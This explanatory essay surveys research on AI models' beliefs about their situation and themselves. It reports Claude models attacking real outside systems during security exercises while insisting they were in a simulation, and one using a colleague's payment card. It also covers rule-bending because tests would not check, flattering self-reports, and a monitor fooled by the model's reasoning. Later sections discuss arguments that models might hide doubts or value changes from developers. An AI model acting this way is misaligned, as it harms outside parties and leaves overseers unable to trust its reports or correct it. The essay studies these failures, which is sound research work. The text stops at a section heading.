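In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security exercises. These were separate from the incident at AISI. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In July the company had said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It now says it should not have made such a strong claim about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.

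Mythos 5 caused the most serious incident. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and explained away signs that it wasn't. Anthropic showed a fresh copy of Mythos 5 each output that the original had received from the systems it was using, without the rest of the record.

| Judgment of the outputs | Real | Simulated | No position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 during the incident | 1% | 72% | 27% |
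| Separate copies, shown one output at a time | 79% | 21% simulated or unclear | – |

The two rows aren't fully comparable, because the copies had to answer a question that nobody asked the original. But even where the original took a position, it called fewer than 2% of the outputs real. It also had information the copies lacked, including the statement that it had no internet access, and it was reasonable to give that some weight.

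That weight should have shrunk as evidence accumulated. Suppose a model starts out 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, then sees independent clues that are each twice as likely in the real world as in a simulation. After 10 clues the odds are about even, and after 20 the probability of a simulation is 0.1%. Real clues are not fully independent, since a perfect replica of the internet would produce all of them, but a security exercise is unlikely to include such a replica.

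Mythos 5's answers moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might. That share later fell to about 15% and then to nearly zero.

An internal research model made a similar mistake after much more thought. The model tested whether the internet was real and concluded that the model itself was in a sealed replica. At one point it considered whether the exercise was set in the future, which fits Hobbhahn's observation about dates. In its reasoning, the model called 31% of the evidence from this period real, while a separate copy called 66% real. When the researchers replayed the period, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time.

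Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise gave it permission. Its conduct depended on what it believed about permission. More signs that the company was real barely changed how often it acted against the target, from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was harmless reading. A direct instruction from the operator lowered the rate to zero.

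### Changing the evidence

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5's conduct depended on believing its target was real by resampling, which means editing the record of a run and restarting the model from that point. The researchers added signs that the target was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without these signs.

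A single line stating that the system was live on the public internet had a much larger effect. With that line, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the belief influenced its conduct, but only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the evidence was weaker, the belief made little difference to what the model did, so training that scored only conduct would have had little effect on the belief.

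Mythos 5 also tended to continue what it had been doing. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it in 90% of runs when given immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since the reminder.

AISI ran its own experiments on the July incident, in which Mythos 5 had targeted a software developer unconnected to the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 statements or hints that the developer was a real person. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also frequently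 went ahead in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

Researchers also asked the models whether the developer was real, and checked the answers for 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the developer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the developer was an AI, but a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model tested, and all of the models' invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated.

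Both investigations are limited because they simulated the outside systems when they restarted a model and relied heavily on other models to classify what it wrote. Anthropic has engaged METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the four earlier incidents with access to Anthropic's records and staff. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is separate and less extensive, and is based only on Anthropic's August risk report.

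### Did training reward the mistake?

If RL rewarded convenient conclusions, models should have reached them more often as training went on. Anthropic searched its training records for episodes in which a model recognised a rule and then argued its way around it. For Mythos 5, the share of such episodes was 3.4% early in RL, 1.7% midway and 2.0% near the end. For the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it stayed at about 2.5%.

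The most common excuse, given in 42% of flagged episodes, was that the tests would not check for the violation. Only 0.5% relied on the claim that the situation wasn't real. In training, then, models mostly bent the rules because of their beliefs about the grader, which are beliefs that reward corrects.

A separate search looked for reckless or dishonest acts that a model excused by saying a website or program was simulated. These acts were concentrated in a small set of computer tasks, some of which could not be solved because of design flaws. In one case, Mythos 5 used a colleague's payment card without clear permission and justified this by saying it was working in a test environment.

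| Model | Share of episodes in these tasks with an act excused this way, early in RL | Share near the end of RL |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 0.65% | 0.14% |
| Opus 5 | not given | 0.21% |
| Mythos 5.1 | not given | 0.022% |

The websites were simulated, so the models' belief was correct, though it did not justify the behaviour. The fall in Mythos 5's rate is evidence against the simple explanation that RL kept strengthening the excuse. So is the comparison with Opus 5, which used the excuse slightly more often late in training but reasoned with much less bias in later tests. Neither result rules out that RL affected beliefs the models didn't write down.

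Other training clearly reduced biased reasoning. Anthropic builds what it calls alignment environments. In one example, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns reward only by accepting failure. The researchers continued training a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through RL, with more of these environments. They measured biased reasoning in 12 kinds of simulated scenario, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 for the midway copy, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the copy trained with the added environments.

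The company had trained a version of Mythos 5 with early examples of these tasks, but it released one trained without them because its employees found that version more usable. It now considers that choice a mistake. The released version's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, which may have had a separate effect.

These tasks reward a model for stopping and don't score its belief about whether anything is real. They may work because a model that can earn reward by stopping has less to gain from deciding that its targets are fake. If so, they remove a reason for that false belief without making the model's beliefs about what is real accurate in general.

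Newer models behave better in simulated versions of the incidents. In one set of scenarios, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outside party in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. But Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the improvement to better values, because the newer Claude models were also much more likely to recognise an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in one in only 2% of runs.

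A model tends to behave better when it suspects that its conduct is being tested, but worse when it thinks its targets are fake.

### Why did Mythos 5 get it wrong?

**Mythos 5 may have learned a base rate from simulated training.** Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards thinking they are in one whenever they are uncertain. This is an example of the selection effect. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because fresh copies of Mythos 5 had the same training and judged most of the outputs to be real. A base rate should also matter less as evidence builds up, but Mythos 5 became less willing to acknowledge real effects as it went on.

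Other models don't consistently share this tendency. Every outside service in AISI's scenarios was simulated, yet all the models except OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra said more often that the services were real than that they were simulated. GPT-6 Astra usually wrote, correctly, that the results it received were fabricated. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which caused one of the four incidents, never described its surroundings as a simulation.

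**A bias towards continuing the task explains more of the evidence.** The one-sided invalid arguments fit this account, but a strong base rate could also produce one-sided errors. An experiment on the internal research model better distinguishes the two explanations. When Anthropic gave the model a command for ending the task without penalty if something had broken, the model gave up in every run within four turns of losing its original target. The command provided no information about whether the internet was real, so a base rate alone would not predict this change in behaviour.

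When the researchers showed this model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never tried to engage the real systems, but it always started looking for other targets that might be simulated.

Part of the bias may come from the model's own earlier text rather than from any pull towards finishing the task. The fading effect of the scope reminder suggests this, and so does a change in Mythos 5's answers. When the system replaced the model's long record with a summary for the second time, the share of answers acknowledging real effects jumped from nearly zero to about 40%, though the task was the same and still unfinished.

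**Mythos 5's statements may not have matched its beliefs.** It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the question included a promise that no operator would read the reply. When it admitted a small chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it said in 56% of cases that it was certain everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of cases.

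Anthropic also used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into a written description. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, the description indicated that they were real. The tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive.

These results are weak evidence that Mythos 5 secretly knew the truth. It may have had no single belief to conceal, since it relied on one view of its situation when it answered questions and acted on another, or on none. Whether it could have predicted its own behavior is a separate question about self-knowledge. Training copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about being watched, then comparing what they do, would test the belief's influence more directly.

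Whatever its cause, the false statement weakened oversight. Anthropic ran the record of the incident through a monitor, another AI model that looks for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when Mythos 5's reasoning was left out, but about 1% when it was included, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

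## Do models hold accurate beliefs about their own values and behaviour?

A model's beliefs about itself cover what it can do, what it values and how it tends to act. Ordinary tasks seldom score these beliefs. A coding model earns the same reward for the same program whether it believes it would never cheat on a test or believes it often would.

Other kinds of training do little more than task reward to make a model's beliefs about itself accurate. Pretraining text can describe only other AI systems. In preference training, raters sometimes compare a model's statements about itself, but they usually don't see how the model behaves elsewhere, so they may prefer a reassuring answer even if it is false.

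### When a job depends on knowing one's limits

Beliefs about competence are the main exception, because an agent that accepts a job it can't finish may be penalised. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding contracts in a row. A model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed. The researchers chose contracts that a model had an even chance of being able to do. Accepting every contract therefore earned nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly which ones it could do would have earned an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

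Every model overestimated its chances of completing the contracts. The models' decisions were roughly rational given those estimates, so they lost money because the estimates were wrong. Some models learned from the failures they could see earlier in the conversation. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the contracts, and its profits rose, whereas GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Sonnet 3.5 had become more cautious but no better at telling which contracts it could complete.

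The error is also large on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked another copy of the same model how likely each finished solution was to be correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
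| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

More RL on such tasks may not correct this, because the usual reward favours attempting a task over declining it, just as it favours guessing at factual questions.

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) rewarded small open models for correctly judging whether they could solve a problem. They first had each model attempt each problem five times to find out which ones it could solve. In training, the model saw a problem and chose either to solve it or to pass it to a stronger system, and the reward depended only on whether that choice matched its earlier results. On mathematics, RL raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy score for these choices from 0.51 to 0.80 (1 is perfect) without reducing its ability to solve problems.

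Supervised training on the same labels, without written reasoning, cut the models' performance in mathematics to about a third of its earlier level on average. Because a model uses the same weights to judge its abilities and to solve problems, the training damaged the abilities it was teaching the model to describe.

### Nine tests of self-prediction

Beliefs about conduct are harder to score, because someone has to measure the conduct first. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did this with nine tests in *Strangers to Themselves*. Six measured demographic bias, misuse of tools under pressure, exam accuracy, giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, and lying under pressure. Two put the model in the role of an airline agent and recorded how often it broke company policy or handed a customer to a human. The last used scenarios that gave the model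 an incentive to blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die.

The twelve entries were six small and mid-sized models, plus three leading models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) that were each entered twice, once with written reasoning and once without.

Each test varied the conditions. In the test of giving in, the conditions were exam subjects, and the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each one. The model then predicted its rate for each subject. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. A model that gave the same prediction for every condition scored zero.

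A model could predict its own behaviour well just by knowing how AI systems usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar therefore asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and also checked whether other models' predictions about themselves matched the tested model's behaviour.

| What the model saw | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general | Average of other models' predictions about themselves |
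|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but even then, asking a model about itself gave no detectable advantage over asking it about AI agents in general. The 0.35 partly reflects averaging, which cancels out some of the noise in individual answers. A closer comparison uses a single model's predictions, which correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

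Seeing their own records didn't make models better than an outsider at predicting their behaviour either. Models shown their measured rates under other conditions scored 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, scored 0.28. The best predictor was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which scored 0.53.

### Was there anything individual to know?

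If all models behaved alike, there would be nothing individual for a model to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the individual share of behaviour as

1 − (*r*/*c*)²

where *r* is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average of the others, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. With *r* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.9, for example, the share is 56%. It came to about 4% for exam accuracy, since models find the same subjects hard, and up to about 97% on the airline tests.

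The airline tests are weak evidence, though, because they had only seven conditions each and the models saw only the start of a long interaction. The test of demographic bias is stronger evidence because it had 33 conditions, the models saw everything that defined each condition, and the individual share was large. Predictions still scored 0.26 whether the question was about the model itself or about AI agents in general.

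The models showed one small sign of knowledge specific to themselves. When they could see the exact questions, their predictions still had a correlation of 0.12 with their own behaviour after the researchers accounted for how other models behaved. Some of that correlation may come from reading the questions well, so it doesn't prove self-knowledge.

### A flattering bias

The one clear effect of asking models about themselves, rather than about AI agents in general, was that they gave more favourable estimates. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, their estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the questions. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, their estimates for themselves were higher.

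The models might hold accurate beliefs about their behaviour but misreport them. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which people say only how many items on a list apply to them. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive item shows how common it is without anyone having to admit to it. On the four tests that used this method, the small and mid-sized models' answers did not correlate with their behaviour. This makes it less likely that the models were simply avoiding embarrassing admissions, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

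On four text-based tests, leading models' self-reports scored only 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with an uncertainty range from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible. Where leading models did predict their own behaviour better, they improved equally at predicting other models, because general capability had given them a better understanding of how AI assistants behave.

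The results for values are less clear, partly because a model's values are hard to measure. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that models endorse in the abstract with their choices in concrete situations. Agreement between the two rose sharply when models could decline to rank two abstract values, but fell to nearly zero or below when they could also answer "depends" about the concrete situations. Part of any reported gap between a model's stated and actual values may come from how the questions are asked.

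Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about habits typical of language models, such as refusing too often, rather than borrowing human personality questions. Across 25 models, the answers had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of the models' behaviour. The correlation was higher for verbosity, at 0.40.

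### Training a model on its own record

The obvious remedy is to measure what a model does and train it to report the result. Blandfort and Pawar tried this on four open models. Each training example showed the model several questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The correct response was the rate at which that model had answered "yes" when measured.

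Training made all four models better at predicting their tendency to say yes, but it also changed that tendency. Suppose a model says yes 80% of the time and training teaches it to report 80%. If the same training lowers its actual rate to 60%, the report describes the model as it was before training. The researchers could measure again and retrain, but that might change the behaviour again. The process settles only when a round of training leaves the behaviour unchanged. Gemma-4-31B came close to this after one round, while Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour changed about five times as much.

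The new knowledge was also narrow. Self-reports improved on the test of demographic bias, but partly because training had made the models behave more like other models. Self-reports on exam accuracy and on giving in to users didn't consistently improve.

### Evidence for privileged access

Other researchers have found signs that a model can know things about itself that an observer with the same training data can't, which they call privileged access. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about a single hypothetical response, such as what the response's second letter would be or whether the response would favour wealth. They trained each model on examples of its own behaviour, and trained a different model on the same examples.

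| Model whose behaviour they tested | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

The advantage ran in both directions, so it can't simply reflect which model is more capable. The observer also had enough data, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that contained no questions about the model itself. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

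Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts a property of its own response by simulating the response internally and then identifying the property. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Llama also lost its advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure. Llama's accuracy was 74.5% and GPT-4o's was 76.5%.

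*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a different objection, that one model may predict another badly just because the two have different training data or learn differently. Later comparisons gave conflicting results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models learned to predict how changes to a prompt would alter an answer, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. But in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its own answer helped others predict its behaviour more than a different model's explanation did, even when the different model was stronger.

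### Models that describe what training taught them

*Tell me about yourself* (2025), by Betley and colleagues, is perhaps the most striking evidence that models can know their own tendencies. They trained models to behave in a particular way without describing the behaviour, and the models could then describe it. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), by Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, repeated the experiments. A model that had learned to choose risky gambles identified itself as risk-seeking in every answer, and one that had learned to write insecure code described its code correctly in 82% of answers. Models that had learned to manipulate a person into saying a secret word gave answers that fitted the word about 70% of the time.

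Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced most of this by adding one fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. The pattern for risk had almost nothing in common with the one for insecure code, so the models had not acquired a general ability to observe themselves. In each case, a single internal shift probably changed both the model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour. This link happens to make the description true, whereas in the earlier example of the agent and the camera, a shared weight changed an untested belief regardless of whether it was true.

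Models describe their own behaviour less accurately when the questions are broader. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models hidden habits and then asked them open questions, such as whether they had any unusual characteristics. Models of three sizes described the habit less than 10% of the time, and larger ones did no better. The researchers then trained a small add-on that made many such models describe their habits. With it, the smallest model described new habits 37.7% of the time, and the largest did so 77.3% of the time.

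The add-on partly worked even on models that other researchers had trained to hide their habits, so these models contained usable information about their behaviour that they did not report. The add-on can also produce false reports, and it did much worse on habits that a model had before the add-on's training began. It described two such habits in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the habit came later.

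### Noticing an injected thought

A more direct way to test introspection is to change a model's internal state and ask whether it detects the change. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters. Lindsey then added that pattern to the model's activity and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, before writing anything that could have revealed it.

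Lindsey requires a model's description of its internal state to be correct and to depend on that state. The model must not infer the description from its own earlier words. It should also represent the fact that it has the thought, rather than just output the injected word. Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces where open models' ability to detect a thought comes from. With only pretraining, Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In experiments on saved copies of OLMo 3.1 32B, supervised training didn't help, but preference training almost eliminated the false alarms and left some correct detections. The improvement depended on comparing a better answer with a worse one, and examples from any subject worked.

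Models developed a modest ability to notice injected thoughts even though nobody rewarded them for it. This counts against a simple version of the claim that unscored beliefs stay wrong. Training also seems to hide some of this ability. When researchers removed the internal pattern behind refusals from Gemma, correct detections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

### How far do the tasks explain the conflict?

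Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate a model's knowledge of what it is about to do from its knowledge of what it tends to do. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models using a method like Binder and colleagues', then tested both kinds of self-knowledge.

| Model | Accuracy about its next response, before → after | Correlation of self-reports with wider behaviour, before → after |
|---|---|---|
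| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

Their tentative explanation is that when a model reads a question, its internal activity already partly represents its next response, so training only has to connect that activity to an answer. The model has no similar representation of how often it lies across hundreds of situations. Its weights determine that rate, but it would have to work through many situations to find it.

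The thoughts Lindsey injected were also present when the model was questioned. Betley and colleagues' models did describe a lasting tendency, but recent, narrow training had made it unusually strong. Neither result implies that an ordinary model knows how often it gives in to users.

*Would this change your answer?* and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reach opposite conclusions about privileged access even though both concern how a model would respond to particular prompts, so the difference in tasks doesn't fully explain the conflicting results. The first compares trained predictors and the second compares written explanations, but no one has yet shown whether that explains the disagreement.

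### Keeping track of one's own knowledge

A model can also be wrong about what it knows at a given moment. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested 28 models on a game in which players watch objects move between containers and sometimes leave the room. Players earn a point for a correct answer about a container's contents and lose half a point for asking or telling another player.

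In one task, the model's teammate had to answer, and the model should speak up only if the contents had changed while the teammate was out. In another, the model had to answer, and it should ask for help only if it had left the room while others stayed behind. A model that always made the same choice would be right half the time.

When models had to act without written reasoning, the most recent ones matched humans at tracking the teammate's knowledge, but no model did notably better than chance at tracking its own knowledge. Ten human players did well at both. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect at both.

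The two tasks aren't exactly parallel, because the model sees the change that its teammate misses, but in its own case it has to allow for a change it can't see. Some of the deficit may therefore come from difficulty reasoning about unseen events rather than about itself. Models succeed when they reason in writing, which suggests that they have the necessary facts and can work out the answer, but don't keep a ready account of what they don't know.

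### Statements about consciousness

A model's beliefs about its own consciousness are an extreme case, because there is no agreed correct answer to score them against. Developers can still reward a particular answer, whether or not it is true.

DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, asked 115 models to choose a creative task for their own enjoyment, carry it out and describe the experience. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and denied experience in 18% of the later descriptions. Rates varied widely by model. GPT-5.1's denials rose from 5% at the start to 85% at the end, while Qwen 3.5 models denied both in 82–95% of cases. The survey can't establish DeTure's claim that developers are training models to misrepresent themselves, because it doesn't show how each model was trained or which answers are false. The survey's introduction also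 mentioned research on introspection, which may have encouraged claims of experience.

The experiment that removed Gemma's refusals gives better evidence that trained denials can suppress true reports, but those reports concerned injected concepts, not experience. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an attempt to get closer to experience by injecting a state associated with pain. The state changed a model's behaviour, and researchers could detect it where the model formed its answer, but the model reported it hardly more often than it reported comparison states. Further training taught the model to name the state without error. The researchers could score those reports because they knew when they had injected the state, but they had no comparable way to check whether the model felt anything.

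## Does anything in training correct moral and philosophical beliefs?

Moral questions, like questions about a model's experience, rarely have answers that developers can check. Nobody can look up whether it is wrong to experiment on pigs, so developers can't write a test that grades the answer for correctness. Training still shapes what models say and believe about morality, but it mostly scores how well they predict people's moral opinions.

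### Predicting moral judgments and being right

Pretraining text is full of moral opinions. A model predicts that text better if it has learned that most writers condemn cruelty to children, so training corrects its beliefs about what people condemn. Preference training then rewards answers that express moral views raters like.

Suppose developers ask raters whether an act is permissible, and a share *r* of them say yes. The model states a probability *q*, and its penalty is the squared gap between *q* and each rater's answer, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The average penalty is

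*r*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *r*)*q*²

which is lowest when *q* = *r*. If 90% of raters approve of the act, training pushes the model to state 0.9. The formula contains nothing about whether the act really is permissible, so the result would be the same if the 90% were wrong. The scoring rule is proper, but it makes the model accurate about the raters.

People's opinions can differ greatly from the truth. A model trained only on the writings of slaveholders would best predict those writings by expecting approval of slavery. Training on modern text corrects that mistake because people have changed their minds, but it doesn't correct mistakes that most people still make.

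Training can correct some of the basis for a model's moral beliefs. Many moral disagreements depend on factual questions that evidence can help answer, such as whether long prison sentences deter crime. Developers can also check consistency by changing the names in a story and seeing whether the model's verdict changes. But a consistent model can still be wrong, since one that always ignores animal suffering would pass this test as easily as one that always takes it into account.

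### What would count as a mistake?

Philosophers disagree about what makes a moral belief mistaken, and their answers determine what training would have to score.

| View | When a moral belief is mistaken | What training would have to score |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism: some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks | When it conflicts with the moral truth, even if everyone holds it | The moral truth, for which nobody has an agreed answer key |
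| Idealised attitudes: the right thing is what people would endorse with full information and careful reflection | When such reflection would lead people to give it up | The outcome of reflection that nobody has completed |
| A strong form of anti-realism: there is no moral truth to discover | Only when it rests on a factual error or contradicts the holder's other beliefs | Facts and consistency |

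Realism leaves the most room for undetected error. If it is correct, a model could agree with every rater and still be wrong.

The view based on idealised attitudes turns ethics into a very difficult prediction problem. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, give the example of someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. If that person would drop the belief after learning all the facts, including how evolution shaped it, the belief is mistaken on this view, even though its truth depends only on human attitudes. A model that predicts what people say today would get this case wrong.

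If moral anti-realism is true, most apparent errors in a model's moral beliefs are not errors. But people can still strongly object when a model's basic values drift during training, even if no fact makes the new values wrong.

These views are themselves philosophical beliefs that training can't check. Dale and Saad point out that people who say morality depends on attitudes normally mean that this is true whatever anyone's attitude to it, and that evolution could have misled people about this claim too. A model that learns to call morality subjective because raters like that answer could be wrong, and no task would reveal the error.

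### Why philosophical skill may lag behind

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and AI safety, has long worried about the difference between philosophical and technical progress. In an interview with the research organisation Forethought, Dai discussed whether leading AIs will inevitably be dangerously worse at philosophy and strategy than at coding, mathematics and science.

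AI systems' philosophical ability may lag behind their programming ability because training gives weaker feedback on philosophy. An automatic test can catch a subtle bug in a program even if no human would have noticed it. A subtle mistake in philosophy lowers the score only if a grader notices it, and a bad argument may score higher than a good one if it is better written. More training therefore improves programming directly, but much of what it teaches in philosophy may be style.

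A lag between AI models' technical skill and their philosophical ability would matter even if they became better philosophers than most people. Suppose AIs make it possible to settle other planets within a decade, but nobody has worked out who should own them or which beings' interests count. People would then have to make those decisions before anyone was ready to make them well.

### Can alignment training suppress doubt?

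Dai has also argued that training an AI to serve humans can make it a worse philosopher. Philosophers haven't settled metaethics, the study of what morality is and whether there are moral truths, so a competent philosopher should be uncertain about it. Some serious positions imply that an AI shouldn't always serve humans. If moral realism is true, morality might require something that people don't want. If an agent's real values are the ones it would reach after long reflection, an AI's real values might differ from any human's. An AI that gives these positions some probability can't be sure that serving humans is right.

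Suppose developers reward signs of firm commitment to human wishes, so that expressing doubt lowers the score. Dai describes several ways a model might adapt. It might adopt a strong form of anti-realism, which makes it easiest to be sure that serving humans isn't wrong. It might profess uncertainty about ethics in general but never apply it to its own values. Or it might keep its doubts and hide them.

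Hiding the doubts would change only what the model reports, whereas adopting anti-realism would change what it believes, for a reason unrelated to whether anti-realism is true. The reward would then reinforce a belief that may be wrong, rather than merely fail to correct it.

Dai sees a similar conflict in training an AI to accept correction. People often misjudge very important matters, so an AI with better judgment would regularly have to accept correction from people who are wrong, and this would be hard to justify to the AI.

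Dai was unsure how much weight the argument deserves. It assumes that a model's philosophical beliefs can affect its motives. It also assumes that alignment requires certainty, which is less obvious. People can doubt the foundations of ethics and still keep their promises. A model could give some probability to views on which serving humans is wrong, yet follow legitimate instructions because its own moral judgment might be mistaken. Developers who score only conduct would have no reason to penalise this doubt. But the conflict would return whenever doubt led the model to refuse or resist something its developers wanted.

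One reader replied that developers could use separate systems for philosophical research and for action. A research system would study moral questions without seeing itself as an agent who must act on the answers. A planning system would use the research on behalf of people or institutions, and simpler tools would follow instructions. Developers would then not need to train the research system to be loyal, so they would have one less reason to penalise its doubts.

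The reader left open whether the conflict would survive this separation. It could survive in at least two places. The planning system must understand the research well enough to apply it, so it may come to share the doubts. And if developers build the research system from a model that has already had alignment training, it may start with the distortions that the separation was meant to avoid.

### When a model meets a debunking argument

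Even if training produces exactly the values developers want, a philosophical argument could later change them. Dale and Saad examine this danger using evolutionary debunking arguments, such as Street's dilemma for moral realists.

An example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce shows how debunking arguments work. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief may still be true, but you have lost your justification for it. In debunking arguments about morality, natural selection plays the role of the pill. Some of these arguments apply to all moral beliefs, while others apply only to a few, such as the belief that humans matter more than other animals.

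These arguments are very controversial, but Dale and Saad point out that an AI could change its values in response to an argument whether or not the argument is sound. They find a risk in every obvious way of preparing a model.

| What developers might do | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Leave debunking arguments out of training | The model meets them after release, and its values change then |
| Remove the knowledge behind the arguments | The relevant ideas are scattered through the training data, and removing them could damage other reasoning |
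| Train the model to ignore all such arguments | A highly capable model would probably respond to them anyway |
| Train it to accept all of them | It soon loses the values its developers intended |
| Train it to accept only the good ones | It may draw the line in the wrong place, or hide how its values have changed |

The last approach sounds the most sensible but is difficult to get right. Suppose a model learns to reject prejudice against other species because the prejudice comes from an evolved loyalty to one's own group. It might then also reject the belief that friends and family deserve special care, since that too may come from group loyalty. Developers can't train a model on every argument, so they have to rely on it to generalise well from the ones they chose.

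If a model expects its developers to withhold it from release when its values change, it also has a reason to hide the change, or to put off thinking about arguments that might change its values. Dale and Saad compare this to a child in a strict religious home who has doubts but doesn't explore them until it is safe to do so. The model would get a perfect score throughout training, but the score would not show what it would come to believe afterwards.

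A model could also make a debunking argument against its own belief that it should serve people. It could argue that the belief came from training that would have rewarded the belief whether or not it was true. This wouldn't show that the belief is false, and the model might have other good reasons for it. But the premise about training could well be correct, and a model that knows how developers train AIs could easily work it out.

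Dale and Saad favour a "parliamentary" approach to alignment, named after the idea of a moral parliament, in which rival moral theories share influence over a decision so that losing confidence in one theory doesn't overturn everything.

### Extending human concepts to new situations

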